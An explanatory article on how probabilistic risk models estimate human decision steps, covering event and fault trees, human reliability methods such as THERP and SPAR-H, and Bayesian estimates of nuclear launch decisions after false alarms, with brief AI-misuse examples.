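# Estimating the probabilities of human decisions in risk models for AI governance and arms control

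## How does a risk model work, and where do human decisions enter it?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating the chance of a bad outcome by splitting it into steps, giving each step a probability and combining them. Engineers developed it for nuclear power plants, where serious accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their likelihood from past cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published one of the first such assessments, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Analysts have since applied the method to spacecraft, surgery, terrorism, nuclear war and, most recently, harm from artificial intelligence.

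Some steps in these models are equipment failures, such as a pipe breaking or a sensor reporting a missile that is not there. Others are decision steps, whose outcome depends on what a person or organisation chooses. For example, an officer may believe an alarm, a leader may order a launch, a government may break a treaty, or a criminal may use an AI system to commit fraud. Calculating the risk requires a probability for both kinds of step.

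### The three questions

Most probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) use a definition of risk from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Analysts using it ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The paper defines risk as the complete list of answers, in which each entry gives a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do.

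Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both come to one expected death, though a planner may want to treat them very differently. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that large.

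Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a last category, "other", for scenarios nobody had thought of. This category also gets a probability, based mainly on the years of operation without such a surprise. According to the NRC, modern assessments also address a fourth question, which is how confident the analysts are in their answers to the first three.

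### Event trees and a worked example

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches into the sequences of events that could follow. In a power plant, the initiating event might be a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. At each branching point, a safety system works or fails, or the operators take the right action or do not. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts estimate how often the initiating event happens, multiply that frequency by the probability of each sequence, and add up the resulting frequencies for sequences that end in the same outcome.

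Two sorts of number go into this. The initiating event has a frequency, so many occurrences a year. Every later step has a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the underlying rule: the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. For an initiating event with yearly frequency *f*, followed by three steps, the rule gives

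yearly frequency of the outcome = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

where *p*₂ applies only to cases that got past the first step, and *p*₃ only to cases that got past the second.

The initiating event can also be a missile alarm, an example from *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early-warning system produces two false alarms a year. A check against a second sensor exposes 99% of them as false. Officers pass 5% of the rest to the national leader, who launches in 10% of those cases.

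| Step | Share that continues | Events per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm occurs | | 2 | 6 months |
| Alarm survives the second sensor | 1% | 0.02 | 50 years |
| Officers pass it upward | 5% | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Leader launches | 10% | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The result is a launch frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the leader's 10% were 0.1% and everything else stayed the same, the result would fall a hundredfold, to 1 in a million a year. Over fifty years, the chance of a launch would be about 1 in 20,000 instead of about 1 in 200.

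An engineer could run thousands of simulated alarms through the second sensor to check whether 1% is about right, but nobody can test the leader's decision that way. Because the calculation multiplies the factors together, uncertainty about any one of them carries over in full to the result, and the most uncertain factor here is the leader's decision.

The leader's 10% applies only to alarms that a second sensor has failed to expose as false and that officers have thought serious enough to report. These alarms are more persuasive than most false alarms, so an estimate based on how people respond to ordinary false alarms would probably be too low.

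A risk model's comparisons are more reliable than its totals. A better sensor that let through 0.5% of false alarms instead of 1% would halve the launch frequency whether the leader's probability of launching is 10% or 0.1%. But this assumes that the leader's behavior stays the same. A leader who knows that the sensor has improved may trust the remaining alarms more, and if that doubled the probability of launching, the gain would disappear.

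The same kind of diagram can be used for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an event tree that begins when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. The initiating event is a company's decision, and the first branch is a decision by criminals.

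### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a bad outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) builds these diagrams from two basic connectors, called gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

The handbook's example of an OR gate is a valve stuck closed. The cause may be a hardware failure, a human error or a test in progress. The human error has its own OR gate, since someone may not have reopened the valve after the last test or may have accidentally closed it during maintenance. The handbook's example of an AND gate is a plant's on-site supply of direct current, which fails only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail.

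When probabilities are small, an OR gate roughly adds them and an AND gate multiplies them. If the valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being shut because of hardware, 3 in 1,000 because of human error and 1 in 1,000 because of testing, the total is about 5 in 1,000, most of it from human error. If each generator fails on 1 occasion in 100 and the battery on 1 in 1,000, both generators and the battery fail together on 1 occasion in 10 million, assuming there is no dependence between the failures. Dependence means that one failure makes another more likely. When failures are dependent, Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to define the second input as "B given A".

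A full assessment combines the event tree with fault trees. Each branching point in the event tree generally represents a system that the plant needs at that moment, and a fault tree for that system gives the probability that it fails, as the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes.

In arms control, much of a fault tree can consist of human behaviour. *Formal risk assessments and nuclear arms control*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives a deliberately simple tree for the use of nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons, which fly at very high speed and can manoeuvre. At the top, an OR gate joins three routes to use: error, miscalculation, and intentional use against a real threat. A technological error requires both a false alarm and a failure to detect that it is false. Miscalculation requires high tension, a false belief that an attack is imminent, and a failure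 to refute that belief. Historical data might show how often people or systems fail to detect a false alarm, but according to the article, the chance that a foreign government holds a false belief can only be estimated by judgement.

In this tree, intentional use is a direct input to the OR gate at the top. Whatever the input probabilities are, the output of an OR gate is at least as probable as its most probable input. So no matter how good the detection of false alarms becomes, the total probability cannot fall below the probability that a leader uses the weapons on purpose.

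### Four kinds of decision step

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides human failures into slips and lapses, mistakes of judgement, and violations of rules. These categories are too narrow for models of war, crime and AI misuse, whose decision steps fall into four kinds.

- **Slips in a routine task** are actions that the person did not intend, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step in a familiar procedure.
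- **Judgements under uncertainty** fail when people do exactly what they meant to do, on a mistaken reading of the situation.
- **Deliberate choices** are those in which people know what they are doing. They range from the well-meant shortcuts that make up most of HSE's violations to a launch order, a breach of a treaty or a crime.
- **Decisions by organisations** fix the conditions under which everyone else acts: the training, the staffing, the need for a second signature, the release of a product.

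One incident can involve, or appear to involve, all of these. On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018) reports that state officials first said an employee had picked the wrong item on a menu, which would have been a slip.

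Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, received a different account. According to *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a supervisor had started a drill by playing a recording that contained both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The employee reported hearing only the second phrase and sending the live alert because they believed the attack was real. Wiley could not vouch for this account because the employee had refused an interview. The FCC's final report accepted it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*. If that finding is correct, the alert was an error of judgement.

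The other two kinds were also present. The night supervisor had deliberately chosen to run the drill at the change of shift, to train the incoming officers at an awkward moment. The agency had no rule requiring a second person to confirm an alert.

How an analyst labels the error determines which rate they need. If it was a slip, they need the rate at which operators choose the wrong item from a menu, which a clearer menu would lower. If it was a misjudgement, they need the rate at which officers mistake a drill for an attack. A clearer menu would not prevent that error, because the officer intends to send the live alert. One of the three officers who heard the recording believed it, but one in three on a single morning is a poor estimate of how often officers will make that mistake.

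Organisational decisions alter the tree itself. After the incident, the agency required two officers to validate every alert. This replaced a single input with an AND gate, but two officers who hear the same misleading recording may well make the same mistake.

### What equipment offers that people often do not

Emergency diesel generators, which power a nuclear plant's safety systems when the outside supply fails, show how good the evidence for an equipment step can be. Idaho National Laboratory estimates their failure probabilities from many repeated trials, recorded by US commercial plants from 1998 to 2022. A generator that starts on a scheduled test might still fail when it is needed, so an earlier analysis by the laboratory compared the industry's figures with what happened when plants needed the generators without warning. The generators' total unreliability in those cases was consistent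 with the industry average.

Equipment has two more advantages. Its behaviour is fairly stable, so a generator under the same maintenance will fail about as often next year as this year, or will age in ways that engineers can track. Equipment also does not react to the model, so publishing a generator's failure rate does not make it fail more often.

A slip in an everyday task comes close to meeting these conditions, but a decision to launch nuclear weapons meets none of them. Analysts have no series of past launch decisions after convincing false alarms from which to estimate a rate. Leaders in an exercise know that it is an exercise. Leaders also leave office, and the same leader may act differently in a quiet year and in a crisis. Opponents may learn from the defences they meet, as Touzet and colleagues note about phishing attackers, whose first hundred failures shape their next attempt.

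More realistic tests of people are possible, but they also create a hazard. Hawaii's agency ran its missile drills without notice to imitate a real emergency. Wiley listed the unusual number of such drills among the conditions that made an error more likely.

### Two senses of probability

Kaplan and Garrick separated two ideas that the word "probability" covers. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, actual or imaginable, which is a property of the world. They reserved "probability" for a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident someone is given what they know.

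They used a basket of well-mixed coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000, to show that a degree of belief can have an exact meaning. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that a blind draw will produce a number no higher than 632. The same scale applies to an event that can happen only once, such as a particular horse winning tomorrow's race.

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguishes three ways of stating a likelihood. The analyst states a frequency for a situation that repeats, and a probability, meaning a degree of belief, for a single venture such as a mission to Mars. If a situation repeats or could repeat, but nobody has yet run the trials, the analyst states a range of possible frequencies and a degree of belief in each. Kaplan thought this third format was the most useful, and it suits many of the human steps in a risk model.

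An analyst can estimate how often people make slips in routine tasks if someone has counted both the errors and the occasions for error. This works only in part for judgements under uncertainty. If officers assess many alarms and later learn which were false, their record yields an error rate, but an analyst who applies that rate to a rare and far more convincing alarm is relying on belief. Deliberate choices can be counted when many people make them, as with fraud, but an analyst can assign only a degree of belief to one leader's decision in one crisis. The same is true of most future decisions by organisations, although an analyst can often look up past ones, such as whether an agency requires a second signature.

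A model that multiplies these together produces a degree of belief, even when most of its factors are frequencies. In the missile example, suppose an analyst thinks the leader's true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The average is about 5%, which gives a launch frequency of roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. But the analyst thinks the true frequency is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and almost all of the average comes from the higher figure. A decision-maker learns far more from seeing both possibilities with their weights.

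Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities. In practice, analysts come close to this for a generator with decades of records. For a launch decision, the evidence is so thin that the probability depends mostly on background assumptions, which differ between analysts. Kaplan and Garrick thought a shortage of data was exactly when probability, in the sense of belief, was needed. However, HSE's advice on human failure includes among the common pitfalls of risk assessment giving a precise probability, usually a very low one, without recording the assumptions or data behind it.

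## Can human error be given a rate, as equipment failure can?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of probabilistic risk assessment that deals with people at work. The nuclear industry developed it because an event tree for a reactor accident needs a probability wherever an operator has to read a gauge, open a valve or respond to an alarm. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, which is how often analysts expect a person to fail at a defined task, as a share of the times the task arises.

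Once analysts have such a number, they can treat it much like the failure rate of a pump. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) give the example of a technician who takes a backup diesel generator offline every Monday to test it. The technician has a 1% chance of forgetting to put it back online, and an inspector who checks straight afterwards misses the mistake one time in ten. So each week the generator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying offline until the next test, even if its machinery is sound. A further check on the fifth day, with a 5% chance of missing the problem, reduces the average share of time the generator is left offline by mistake to about 6 in 10,000.

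The arithmetic is easy. The harder matter is where the 1% comes from, and the industry's methods differ mainly in how they answer that.

### THERP: breaking a task into steps

Swain and Guttmann's handbook sets out the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), which is still one of the most widely used methods. The analyst breaks a job into small steps and lists the likely errors at each, separating omissions (leaving a step out) from commissions (doing it wrongly). The analyst then takes a probability for each error from the handbook's tables, adjusts it for the working conditions, and combines the probabilities in an event tree.

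Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, apply the method to a small leak of cooling water from a reactor. Two operators in the control room follow a written emergency procedure to cool the reactor down, while a third works on valves elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain studied the layout of the control panels and asked operators how they saw each task. They then looked up values such as these:

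| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a step of a long written procedure that has no boxes to tick | 1 in 100 |
| Misreading a value from a graph | 1 in 100 |
| Misreading a chart recorder | 6 in 1,000 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among similar ones, told apart only by labels | 3 in 1,000 |
| Choosing the wrong switch in a clearly grouped set | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a digital display | 1 in 1,000 |

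These values apply to experienced staff on a normal day. To account for the stress of an emergency, Bell and Swain doubled the probabilities for simple steps and multiplied those for continuous monitoring by five, so the chance of misreading the pressure on the chart recorder rose from 0.6% to 3%. They doubled the figures again for the operator outside the control room, who had to wear protective clothing.

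Each table entry also has an error factor, usually 3 in this example. Dividing and multiplying the entry by that factor gives a range meant to cover 90% of cases, so an entry of 1 in 100 with a factor of 3 has a range of about 1 in 300 to 3 in 100. Bell and Swain state that these ranges rest on judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. Most entries are extrapolations from similar tasks in other settings, because records of errors in nuclear plants were scarce.

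Nine of the 27 possible errors in the control room would each be enough to make the cooldown fail. The second operator would be giving most of his attention to directing the colleague at the valves by telephone, so Bell and Swain judged that he would notice about half of the first operator's mistakes. On that assumption, the chance of failure was about 8%.

The same figures give about 15% for one operator working alone and about 0.5% for two operators whose errors are independent. The judgement about how much attention the second operator pays therefore matters far more than any single entry in the tables.

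### Two people who make the same mistake

THERP has a formula for this kind of dependence. Suppose the second person would fail at the task with probability *k* if the first person's failure had no influence. Given that the first person has failed, the second person's probability of failing becomes

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

where *d* is the degree of dependence. Swain and Guttmann allowed five values of *d*: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. For two officers who each misjudge an alarm 1% of the time, the results are as follows.

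| Dependence | *d* | Second officer fails, given that the first has | Both fail, about one time in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 660 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

A model that treats the officers as independent when their dependence is actually high understates the chance of a joint failure fiftyfold. Under high dependence, a more reliable second officer also helps little. Even if that officer errs only once in 1,000 alarms, the pair still fails about once in 200. Reducing the dependence from high to low, perhaps by giving each officer a separate source of information, cuts joint failures more than eightfold. The same would hold if the second check were an AI system whose advice the officer tended to accept.

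Analysts have to choose the level of dependence themselves, and Bell and Swain concede that there are no fixed rules for choosing it. They suggest first asking whether the two actions are completely independent or completely dependent. If they are neither, the analyst picks high dependence if the actions seem closer to completely dependent, low if they seem closer to independent, and moderate when unsure.

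The fractions are also poorly supported. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook's writers assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park made a first attempt at a revision, using records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For each pair of actions, they took the trials in which the first action failed and calculated the share in which the second also failed. In the eight pairs they show, the implied degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, above THERP's values for low and moderate dependence.

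The counts are tiny, however. One estimate of 33% comes from just three failures of the first action, one of which was followed by a failure of the second. Yang and Park had no measurement of *k*, so they borrowed a value of 1 in 1,000 from another method, although the students failed the first action of these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials. If the students were nearly as bad at the second action, much of the apparent dependence is only inexperience. In one pair, a quarter of those who failed the first action also failed the second, but a group that failed the second action a quarter of the time regardless of the first would produce the same result with no dependence. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are extending it.

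### SPAR-H: a base rate and multipliers

Breaking every task into steps takes a long time. Gertman and colleagues published a quicker method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), for the NRC in 2005. It has only two base error rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight conditions, including the time available, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the procedures, and multiplies the base rate by a factor for each rating.

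Take an operator who must diagnose a fault with barely enough time (a multiplier of 10), under extreme stress (5), in a highly complex situation (5). The product is

0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2.5

which cannot be a probability. When three or more conditions are adverse, the analyst therefore applies a correction. With *p* for the base rate and *M* for the product of the multipliers, which is 250 here,

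*pM* / (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1) = 2.5 / 3.49 ≈ 0.72

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. The base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 250 gives odds of 250 to 99, or 250 failures in every 349 attempts, which is again 72%. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

Adding a third adverse condition ought to make failure noticeably more likely, but it can have almost no effect because it also triggers the correction. With only the time pressure and the extreme stress, no correction applies and the result is 50%. If the task is also moderately complex, for which the multiplier is 2, the raw product is exactly 1, and the correction reduces it to 50.3%.

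The multipliers are also less well founded than they look. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe SPAR-H as reliable and easy to use, but they found gaps in the documents its users rely on and set out to supply the missing history of the multipliers. Some of the multipliers derive from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sets of measurements.

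### ATHEANA: when the wrong action looks right

THERP and SPAR-H work best for slips and forgotten steps. Some of the worst errors in accidents have been misjudgements by people misled by the situation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument led them to think the system was too full, when it was losing water. The procedure in Bell and Swain's example tells operators to throttle the same water supply. Bell and Swain cited the Three Mile Island accident as their reason for removing the two possible errors in that step from the main calculation and leaving them for separate treatment.

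A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the NRC developed after THERP, starts from cases like this. Its users look for ways an accident could differ from the one the operators have trained for, so that the instruments, procedures and past experience all point to the wrong action. They estimate how often each misleading situation would arise and how likely the operators would be to take the wrong action in it, multiply the two, and add up the results for all the situations.

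Suppose, with invented figures, that a misleading set of readings appears in 1 in 100 accidents of some type, and that half of all crews would then shut off a pump they need. In the other 99 accidents the chance of that mistake is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(0.01 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.006

and more than four-fifths of it comes from the rare misleading case. An analyst who had watched crews only in ordinary accidents would have put the total at 0.001.

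An analyst who applied ATHEANA to false missile alarms would at least have to describe the rare alarm that several instruments seem to confirm. But ATHEANA has no tables of probabilities. Experts estimate them, so the result depends on whether those experts can judge how a crew would behave in a situation that few crews have faced.

### IDHEAS: the regulator's current method

NRC staff developed a newer method in 2019 and published the full version in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022). The agency has begun to apply it and has been exploring a move from SPAR-H to the new method.

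IDHEAS-ECA separates two ways of failing. A crew may need more time than it has, or it may have enough time and still get the task wrong. If the probabilities of these are *P*t and *P*c, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − *P*t) × (1 − *P*c)

For example, a 5% chance of running out of time (*P*t) and a 2% chance of a mistake (*P*c) give a total of about 7%. To find *P*t, the analyst compares the spread of times crews need with the spread of times the accident allows. Tests of crews on a simulator can supply much of that evidence. To find *P*c, the analyst separately considers whether people notice the relevant information, understand it, decide correctly, carry out the decision and coordinate with other teams. Each of these has its own table of conditions that make failure more likely.

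The NRC has also replaced THERP's five levels of dependence with a more detailed model, in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. If one officer has wrongly declared an alarm genuine, the next officer may have less time and may start from a colleague's mistaken account. The analyst adjusts the second officer's probability of error for those changes. This reasoning is easier to check than a bare label of "high", though the analyst must still judge how large each change is.

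### Testing the predictions

For a long time, assessors could compare HRA methods only with one another or with an ideal. The NRC, for instance, evaluated them against a list of good practices it had issued in 2005, but an analyst can follow good practices and still predict the wrong error probability.

The International HRA Empirical Study differed from earlier benchmarks mainly in comparing predictions with data on what people did, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. Operating crews from nuclear plants faced simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Separate teams of analysts, using different methods, predicted how the crews would do on actions chosen in advance. An independent group of experts compared the predictions with the results, as the NRC describes. The group assessed both the analysts'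 probabilities and their reasons for expecting trouble.

The crews faced two kinds of accident. In one, a tube bursts in a steam generator, and radioactive water leaks from the reactor into the separate circuit that makes steam for the turbines. In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply and can no longer carry heat away from the reactor. The NRC lists nine human actions for the burst tube and four for the loss of water.

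The predictions did not closely match the crews' performance. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the analysts underestimated failures in one accident scenario and overestimated them in another. It puts the spread of the predicted and observed results at nearly a factor of 1,000. That is wider than the factor of 100 between a leader who launches on 10% of convincing false alarms and one who launches on 0.1%.

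Some of this spread reflects the limits of the experiment. Simulator time is expensive, so few crews take part, and each provides little evidence about any one action. If ten crews attempt an action and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A study of that size can show that a method is wrong to predict near-certain success where half the crews fail, but it is too small to confirm a predicted failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

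The international study also left open whether teams using different methods disagreed because of the methods or because of the teams. Researchers then ran a second study on the simulator of a US plant, and *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports it in full. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) gives the second study's purpose as confirming and expanding on the findings from Halden. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019), a series of papers on both studies, includes comparisons between analysts who used the same method.

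*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* finds that the quality of an analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, and attributes differences in approach to a lack of clear guidance. In SPAR-H, differences in judgment can easily lead to very different estimates. Suppose two analysts correctly apply the method to the same diagnosis. One thinks the crew has adequate time and is under high stress, which gives multipliers of 1 and 2 and an error probability of 2%. The other thinks the time is barely adequate and the stress extreme, which gives an error probability of 50%.

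Better data might narrow the range. South Korea's HuREX and the NRC's SACADA collect records from full-scale simulators. Idaho National Laboratory has added a cheaper programme, the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP), which uses simpler simulators and has tested 36 professional operators and 36 students. Yang and Park took their data from SHEEP, but had to use the students' records because the professionals hardly ever made errors on it.

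Because professionals make so few errors, their error rate is hard to measure. Observing ten errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10,000 attempts. Students make errors more often, and so do crews in very difficult scenarios, but the analyst then has to infer the rate for trained staff in the situation of interest from theirs. The laboratory has proposed a way to infer full-scale results from simplified trials. Such inferences require assumptions that a count of generator starts does not.

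Human error can be given a rate in a limited sense. For routine steps, the tables give a reasonable starting point, though even their compilers put the uncertainty at a factor of about three in either direction. For diagnosis under pressure, a single analyst's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities adequate for comparing different arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. For example, an analyst can use them to show that a checklist with boxes to tick is safer than one without.

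### From the alarm operator to the head of state

All four methods depend on a standard of correct performance. For example, a valve should be open or shut, and a gauge has a true reading. Bell and Swain define errors as mistakes in assigned tasks. They leave out sabotage and assume that everyone acts in what they believe to be the plant's best interests, so someone who departs from a procedure does so because another way seems safer, cheaper or more efficient.

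The tables have an even narrower scope, covering only qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working under ordinary management in a reasonably comfortable control room. Bell and Swain also warn that there is relatively little information about errors of interpretation and decision-making. For failures of diagnosis, they refer to a separate model that gives a single probability of failure for the whole control-room crew, based on the time since the first clear sign of trouble.

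An operator who watches for missile launches fits this framework fairly well, because the operator has a defined task, a written procedure and regular training, and investigators can usually establish later whether an alarm was genuine. Some of the necessary numbers have close counterparts in a power plant. For example, the handbook available to Bell and Swain gives a 5% chance that an operator with ten alarms sounding at once will fail to respond to a particular one. A military organisation could measure its own operators' failure rate in exercises, though their familiarity with exercises would probably make the measured rate too low.

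A head of state who must decide whether to launch has no such task. No procedure gives the correct answer, and advisers with the same information may disagree about it. Launching on a false alarm is a catastrophe, though the leader may have followed the country's declared policy exactly, and people will dispute whether launching was right even if the alarm was genuine. The decision depends on the leader's aims and beliefs about the enemy, which none of SPAR-H's eight conditions covers.

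The SPAR-H formula gives a 72% chance of a wrong diagnosis when the leader has barely enough time, is under extreme stress and faces a highly complex situation. But the formula's base rate of 0.01 describes trained operators diagnosing reactor faults, and the result can't be used to predict whether a leader who has misread the warning would launch, wait or ask for more information.

The probability of the leader's own choice has to come from another source, but HRA can still supply other parts of the same model. The National Academies suggest that narrower questions, such as whether the communications in a nuclear command system work as intended, may be easier to answer than the overall risk of war. Analysts could estimate how often an officer misreads a display, how often a message reaches the leader late or garbled, and how often two people who are supposed to check each other make the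 same mistake.

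## How can a decision be estimated when it has never or almost never been taken?

No national leader has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so dividing launches by alarms gives a rate of zero. But a short run of alarms without a launch would be unsurprising even if leaders launched in response to one alarm in ten. Analysts who need a probability for this decision therefore have to get more from the record than a simple count. Some treat each alarm that ended without a launch as a trial that could have ended in one. Others study near misses, incidents that moved towards war but stopped short of it, and ask how easily each could have gone further.

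Governments offer little help in estimating such decisions. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The published estimates come from a few researchers using unclassified material.

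### Estimating a rate from no events

Suppose a leader who receives a convincing false alarm launches with an unknown probability *p*. Before looking at the record, the analyst spreads belief over the possible values of *p*. This starting spread is the prior, and a uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If *p* is the chance of a launch, the chance of *n* alarms in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under Bayes's rule, the analyst multiplies the prior by that quantity and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The area under (1 − *p*)ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(*n* + 1), so the rescaled density is

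*f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

and its mean is

∫ *p* (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses this density for events with effectively no recorded occurrences. The mean is the same as if the analyst had added two imaginary alarms to the record, one that led to a launch and one that did not.

After five alarms without a launch, the mean estimate of *p* is 1/7, or about 14%, and there is still a 5% chance that *p* is above 39%. After 50 such alarms, the mean is 1/52, or 1.9%, with a 5% chance that *p* is above 5.7%.

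These results depend on the choice of a uniform prior. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, describes it as the usual choice among Bayesian statisticians when nothing is known about a quantity. It amounts to adding half an imaginary launch and half an imaginary refusal, so the mean after *n* quiet alarms is 0.5/(*n* + 1). An analyst might also begin with a strong belief that leaders hardly ever launch on a warning, equivalent to having seen one launch in 1,000 earlier cases. The three priors give these mean estimates:

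| Prior | No alarms yet | 1 alarm, no launch | 5 alarms, no launch | 50 alarms, no launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 33% | 14% | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 25% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Strong belief in restraint | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With five alarms, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and almost all of the difference comes from the analyst's prior beliefs. Even the uniform and Jeffreys priors, both meant to express ignorance, give estimates that differ by nearly a factor of two after 50 alarms. The analyst would learn much more only from a launch. More alarms without a launch would not close the gap between these two priors, because the ratio of their mean estimates approaches two as the number of alarms grows.

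The formula also treats all the alarms as repetitions of one experiment with the same *p*. But an alarm that shows a single missile in a quiet year is weak evidence of what a leader would do in a crisis with dozens of missiles on the screen.

### A model of war by false alarm

Barrett and colleagues put this estimate into a fault tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. They followed the American procedure for handling warnings and assumed that Russia's was roughly equivalent. When one sensor system indicates a possible attack, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor supports the warning, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who must decide before incoming missiles could disrupt a coordinated response.

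There is much less evidence for each successive step in this sequence. From 1977 to 1983 the United States held 999 Missile Display Conferences, between 43 and 255 a year, and six Threat Assessment Conferences, two in each of three years. As far as is publicly known, it has never held a Missile Attack Conference over a false alarm. The nearest equivalent occurred in Russia in 1995, when the warning system identified a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to authorise a launch but did not authorise one.

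That single case is the only data on the leader's decision. In the supplement to their article, Barrett and colleagues set *n* = 1 for periods of low tension, which gives the density 2(1 − *p*) and a mean launch probability of one in three. They found no applicable case during a crisis, so for crises they used the uniform prior alone, with a mean of one in two. These figures are high because there is so little data, and they don't measure how ready leaders are to launch.

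For the other steps there was more to go on:

- The yearly probability of a US–Russian crisis lies between 0 and 6%, with 2% most likely. The 2% comes from counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only such crisis in 50 years.
- A crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.
- False alarms arrive at random, at the rates recorded from 1977 to 1983.
- During a crisis, one unresolved warning from a single sensor system can be enough to start the process that leads to the president.
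- Nuclear terrorism could also imitate an attack, at a rate based on a survey of security experts.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a new value for each uncertain input from its range. The mean result was a 2% chance of inadvertent war each year, and the median was 0.9%. The mean is higher because a minority of runs combined several unfavourable inputs. The middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350.

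In a variant called "Safe Calm", leaders never believe a false alarm outside a crisis. The mean risk fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a 90% range from 0.001% to 5%. Crises therefore account for about half the mean risk in the main version, although its inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis. Lowering the standard of evidence in a crisis adds this much risk because single-sensor warnings are more than 100 times as common as warnings supported by a second sensor.

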